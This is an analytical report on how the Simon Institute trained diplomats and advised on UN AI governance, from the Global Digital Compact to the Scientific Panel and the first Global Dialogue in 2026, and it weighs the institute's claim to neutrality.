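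SI's comments on the zero draft, made two months after the course, are a further test of the course's influence. SebastianSchmidt (2024) summarised the seven-page response for the EA Forum in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*. SI praised the draft for being ambitious and precise, and for proposing new bodies while still using existing ones. But it wanted the compact to distinguish narrow from advanced AI and to set "red lines", thresholds beyond which the risk would be unacceptable. It also wanted recognition of what the Global South contributes to the AI supply chain, and objected that the draft left open where and how countries would make decisions about AI. The adopted compact has no red lines and does not treat advanced AI separately, so any diplomats the course persuaded on these two points did not get them into the text.

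### Training negotiators while making recommendations

In its 2022 review of its first year, the Simon Institute (SI) told potential supporters that "we do not make policy recommendations ourselves". It described this as a way to avoid doing harm, and said it would instead work with subject experts who had policy ideas and focus on helping people understand risk and make decisions. The rule was not meant to be permanent, since SI also said it was preparing for a time when people could promote well-vetted recommendations widely.

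Within months, SI had drawn up its *SI OCA Plan* (2022), a strategy for influencing Our Common Agenda. For the GDC, the goal was to "ensure input on transformative AI safety", and SI planned to write a submission and meet the UN's technology envoy. Its general tactics included briefing member states to build diplomatic support for "future-oriented ideas", so the briefings were partly meant to win diplomats over. However, SI had not yet decided how to seek diplomatic support on the GDC itself, so the plan does not show that SI designed the New York course, 19 months later, as lobbying.

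An organisation can reasonably teach diplomats about a negotiation and also make a submission to it. Diplomats hear from interested parties every day and know that think tanks have opinions. Someone who has studied a negotiation closely enough to teach it will usually have views about the result. Any delegate could read SI's published submission. Participants also heard from a UN official and an employee of an AI company, though the company had its own interests.

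But a teacher has influence that an ordinary advocate does not. SI chose which risks to explain and which ways of governing AI to present, and people with no prior knowledge are the least able to notice what is missing. In February, the first session covered narrow and more general AI, and the third taught that different kinds of AI need different governance. In April, SI criticised the zero draft for treating AI as a single technology. The distinction is sensible, and many experts would teach it, but participants were learning it from an organisation that would soon want it in the compact. SI could have solved most of this problem by handing out its submission at the start and telling participants where other experts disagreed.

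Small missions have the most to gain from such a course, but they also have the most reason to worry about this, because a diplomat who covers five subjects may have nobody to ask about a trainer's claims. A large delegation can check them with experts at home. SI's 2022 plan noted that governments in the Global South were short of resources for this work, and that Russia worried that "selected elites", not member states, might set the agenda of the Summit of the Future. A course by a Geneva think tank with American and European donors could add to that suspicion, even if everything in it was accurate.

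SI says it was a neutral facilitator. *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, a Luma event page for a visit to San Francisco after the compact's adoption, describes SI as respected by diplomats and international organisations for its "neutral facilitation" of processes such as the GDC. The formal facilitators were Sweden and Zambia. SI can fairly claim to have been neutral between governments, since it helped diplomats from many countries understand the subject without working for any one of them. But it was not neutral about the text, on which it made recommendations both before and after the course.

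The same page also makes it harder for SI to claim neutrality between governments. In its section on SI's current work, it states that "the West needs a two-pronged approach to keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check" and that export controls help but better American diplomacy is also needed. SI wanted that diplomacy to reduce fear and misunderstanding between the United States and China, and it was seeking both countries' support for the scientific panel. A Chinese diplomat who read the page might still doubt SI's neutrality.

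## Briefings and negotiation support for the UN's new AI bodies, 2024 to 2026

By 2025 SI was training diplomats in Geneva as well as New York. Digital Watch lists a three-part AI Governance Briefing Series for the permanent missions there, live demonstrations of AI systems, briefings on single topics, workshops for negotiators, and talks or courses for diplomats who ask for them. SI also advised some policymakers privately. The list doesn't give dates, attendance figures, or the subjects of the three briefings.

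Unlike the one-day course in New York, a series of three briefings gives diplomats time to take questions back to colleagues. It also gives them repeated contact with an unfamiliar subject, which SI had concluded in 2022 that officials needed. But a diplomat who has to cover five subjects may well miss the second briefing.

### Demonstrations, compute and shared benefits

In SI's first year, officials had found talk of extreme risks too speculative. Live demonstrations address this problem, because a diplomat who watches a system write and run a program doesn't have to take a trainer's word for what AI can do. But the trainer picks the task, and demonstrations quickly become outdated. In its first report, the Scientific Panel put the doubling time for AI agents' capacity on software tasks at roughly four to seven months, according to the summary in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening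 US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, capacity would have doubled at least twice between a demonstration in January 2025 and July 2026.

SI also gave briefings on compute governance. "Compute" means the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI, and compute governance uses control over that hardware to influence who can build powerful systems and on what terms. A government might, for example, restrict chip exports or make companies report very large training runs. This is feasible because so few companies can make the hardware. In a submission to the Global Dialogue, CFG, a European think tank, pointed out that TSMC makes most of the advanced chips AI runs on, ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them, and Nvidia controls most of the market for AI processors. CFG argued that rules about how people use AI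 cannot affect these companies' decisions.

Most missions represent countries that have very little of this hardware. By the panel's count, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 per cent. For most diplomats, compute governance is therefore partly a question of how their country can get computing power.

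SI's other topic was benefit-sharing, in which the countries and companies that lead in AI pass on some of the gains, for instance by providing access to models, computing power, training or money. Many diplomats will know the phrase from biodiversity talks, where it refers to sharing the profits from a country's plants and microbes with that country. Benefit-sharing was a shrewd topic for an audience of diplomats, because in the consultations before the first Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

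The two topics can conflict, since export controls keep chips from some countries and benefit-sharing is meant to spread them. It is unclear how SI's trainers handled this.

### Designing the panel and the dialogue

The Global Digital Compact left most details of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to later talks. Costa Rica, SI's partner for the New York course, led these talks with Spain. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University called them "arduous" in the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). According to Digital Watch's profile of SI, the institute ran workshops to support the negotiations on both bodies, wrote a report on how to structure them, and made recommendations during 2025. The profile doesn't name the delegations that attended the workshops.

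Delegates had to settle who would pick the experts, how independent those experts would be, and what they would report and to whom. The hardest question was how much say to give governments. The first draft, dated 19 March 2025, split the panel into an Expert Committee and an Advisory Committee that the General Assembly would elect. In Derechos Digitales' *Written Follow-up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven civil society organisations and three researchers objected that the draft did not explain when the Advisory Committee would contribute to the panel's reports or how much weight its views would carry. They feared that the committee could "mediate or neutralise" what the experts wrote.

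The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a second body, an advisory council that could review the experts' annual report and add footnotes. Governments could then presumably record disagreements without changing the experts' findings.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, said in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating its members. Richer countries, he said, strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

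Both sides could cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries. Governments find it hard to disown a report they have approved this way, but approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Each round of assessment also takes six or seven years, which is longer than a panel on AI could wait. Working faster has a drawback too, because AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) noted.

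Governments agreed more easily that large technology companies should have no undue influence, since industry pays for much of the research the panel would assess. They were also wary of the UN itself. Oweke describes UN agencies competing for money and mandates, and lobbying governments for positions that would strengthen one agency at another's expense.

### What resolution 79/325 decided

By June, a revised draft from the United Nations (2025) provided for a single panel of 40 experts serving in their personal capacity. The General Assembly adopted that structure on 26 August in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

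Under the resolution, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, which gives the developing countries a little of what they wanted. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when they apply and while they serve. The civil society groups had asked in April for this continuing disclosure.

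The panel produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year that synthesises existing research. It can also produce briefs on particular themes. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

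The Dialogue meets every year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and its two co-chairs write a summary. *Global governance of AI*, the IPU's briefing for members of parliament, notes that neither body can set binding rules for governments or companies.

Governments left the panel's working methods almost entirely open because, Oweke writes, they could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The panel's leaders therefore have to write its rules on matters such as reviewing drafts and making decisions. At the IPCC, member states decide these matters. The question of who would run the secretariat also came up again. Oweke says governments did not want to give it to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and in the resolution they asked for support from across the UN system. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway,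 with members from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. The March draft had named the same three bodies.

### SI's aims and the result

According to SI's event page on Luma, its broad aim up to September 2025 was a panel that could quickly build consensus on new AI capabilities and risks, support evidence-based talks between countries, and win the backing of both the United States and China.

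The resolution serves the first two aims fairly well. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and presented a preliminary report four months later, and the Dialogue gives governments a fixed occasion to discuss the panel's findings. But on this evidence, SI can claim little credit for either. Governments had already promised both bodies in 2024, and many other groups wanted a fast, independent panel. The civil society letter, with its specific request for continuing disclosure, matches the final text more closely than SI's general aims do.

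The United States had backed the resolution, which member states adopted by consensus, but it objected when the General Assembly came to appoint the members in February 2026. According to the Inquirer, its representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI" to international bodies open to authoritarian influence, and called the selection "nontransparent". More than 2,600 people had applied. The UN's digital office, ITU and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Better-trained diplomats in Geneva or New York could hardly have prevented the objection, because it reflected the Trump administration's general view of international control over AI.

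### The first Global Dialogue

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue, which met at Geneva's Palexpo convention centre on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its themes were AI's opportunities and implications, the divide between countries with and without AI, safety, and human rights, according to a United Nations notice (2026). Governments and others had sent more than 1,500 written submissions. The United States took part at working level.

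The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its report but declined to make policy recommendations, saying this would politicise the evidence. Two days later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had still not explained how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

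Tanner and colleagues summarised a private discussion held later in July, at which several participants called the Dialogue a glass half full. More than one saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape global AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract.

SI held an official side event on the first day with Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. It covered how scientific collaboration could make AI safer and turn shared evidence into action in different countries. Nearly 200 people came from governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society, according to the institute's *I-AIIG Co-hosts Official Side Event of the First UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

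The speakers included Ressa; Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy; Shen Jian, China's deputy ambassador in Geneva; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell argued for a "safe envelope" within which AI developers could innovate, with internationally agreed limits on how systems behave. Xue Lan, the dean of the Tsinghua institute, said political tensions should not stop scientists from working together and objected to excluding researchers because of their nationality. He proposed "safe zones" for joint work on subjects such as AI safety. Song Haitao, a member of the Scientific Panel, wanted companies to give scientists more access to their most advanced systems and to computing power.

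SI's own speaker was Renata Dwan, who had been the UN's guest at the 2024 New York course and had since moved to SI, where she directed its work on technology diplomacy. She knew the UN's side of the compact from experience.

This was a panel discussion, so the attendance figure is little help in estimating how many diplomats SI had trained. The event does show that SI could work with a leading Chinese university and put a Chinese diplomat on the same programme as Western researchers, despite the Western slant of its Luma page. The institute's account lists no American government speaker.

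### After July 2026

The State of Geneva's *Convening the Frontier* (2026) lists SI researcher Julia Chen as a speaker at a free, hour-long public session on Geneva's role in AI diplomacy that same week. There is no known SI training since then, nor any known announcement of one for the two large meetings in 2027.

The first of these is the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May. It will involve more bargaining than the first, because its co-chairs have to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. New York missions will therefore have more use for negotiation support than Geneva missions had in 2026. SI would not be the only organization working with diplomats there. The UN Foundation, a partner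 in the July side event, had already brought ambassadors together for two hours in February to discuss the two bodies (UN Foundation, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy*, 2026).

Switzerland will then host the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June, according to Pax Christi International's *Governing AI in Geneva*. The summit is part of a separate series outside the UN. SI has taken an interest in that series too, and Stauffer co-wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* with Velasco, Martinet and many others.

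### Other trainings in Geneva

Diplomats in Geneva have many other trainings available, including several from DiploFoundation, the non-profit that runs Digital Watch. DiploFoundation holds regular invitation-only briefings for missions, and one in March 2026 covered which Geneva institutions do what in AI governance (Geneva Internet Platform, *Tech attache briefing*, 2026). It also hosts a monthly lunch, "First AI Tuesday", in the run-up to the 2027 Geneva summit (Digital Watch, *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI*). Its online courses take more time, though it shortened them from eight weeks to four in 2025 to suit working professionals (Digital Watch, *AI apprenticeships and short courses advance online learning*).

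UNITAR, SI's partner in New York, runs a workshop on digital diplomacy and AI that is open to Geneva missions. In October 2025, UN Geneva included a briefing on AI literacy in its introduction for new diplomats (UN Geneva, 2025).

SI's New York course took one day and was free, while the Geneva Graduate Institute charges CHF 880 for a two-day course. The first day of the Geneva course covers the history of internet governance and American, European and Chinese approaches to AI. On the second, participants negotiate a mock agreement on internet governance. Two other modules, listed in the Graduate Institute's *AI Essentials*, cost the same and teach diplomats to use AI in their daily work and in negotiations.

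SI differs most from the other organisers in its subject. It concentrates on the most advanced AI systems, and its concerns include a possible loss of human control, while the others mainly advertise help with following AI policy or using AI at work. A diplomat who wants to follow the safety chapters of the panel's report would probably learn more from SI, but one who needs practice in bargaining might do better with the CHF 880 training.

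There seems to be no published evaluation of SI's AI trainings that would test such a guess. SI may have collected feedback privately, as it did after one event in its first year. The Geneva series would be the easiest format to evaluate, because SI could ask the same missions the same questions before the first briefing and after the third.
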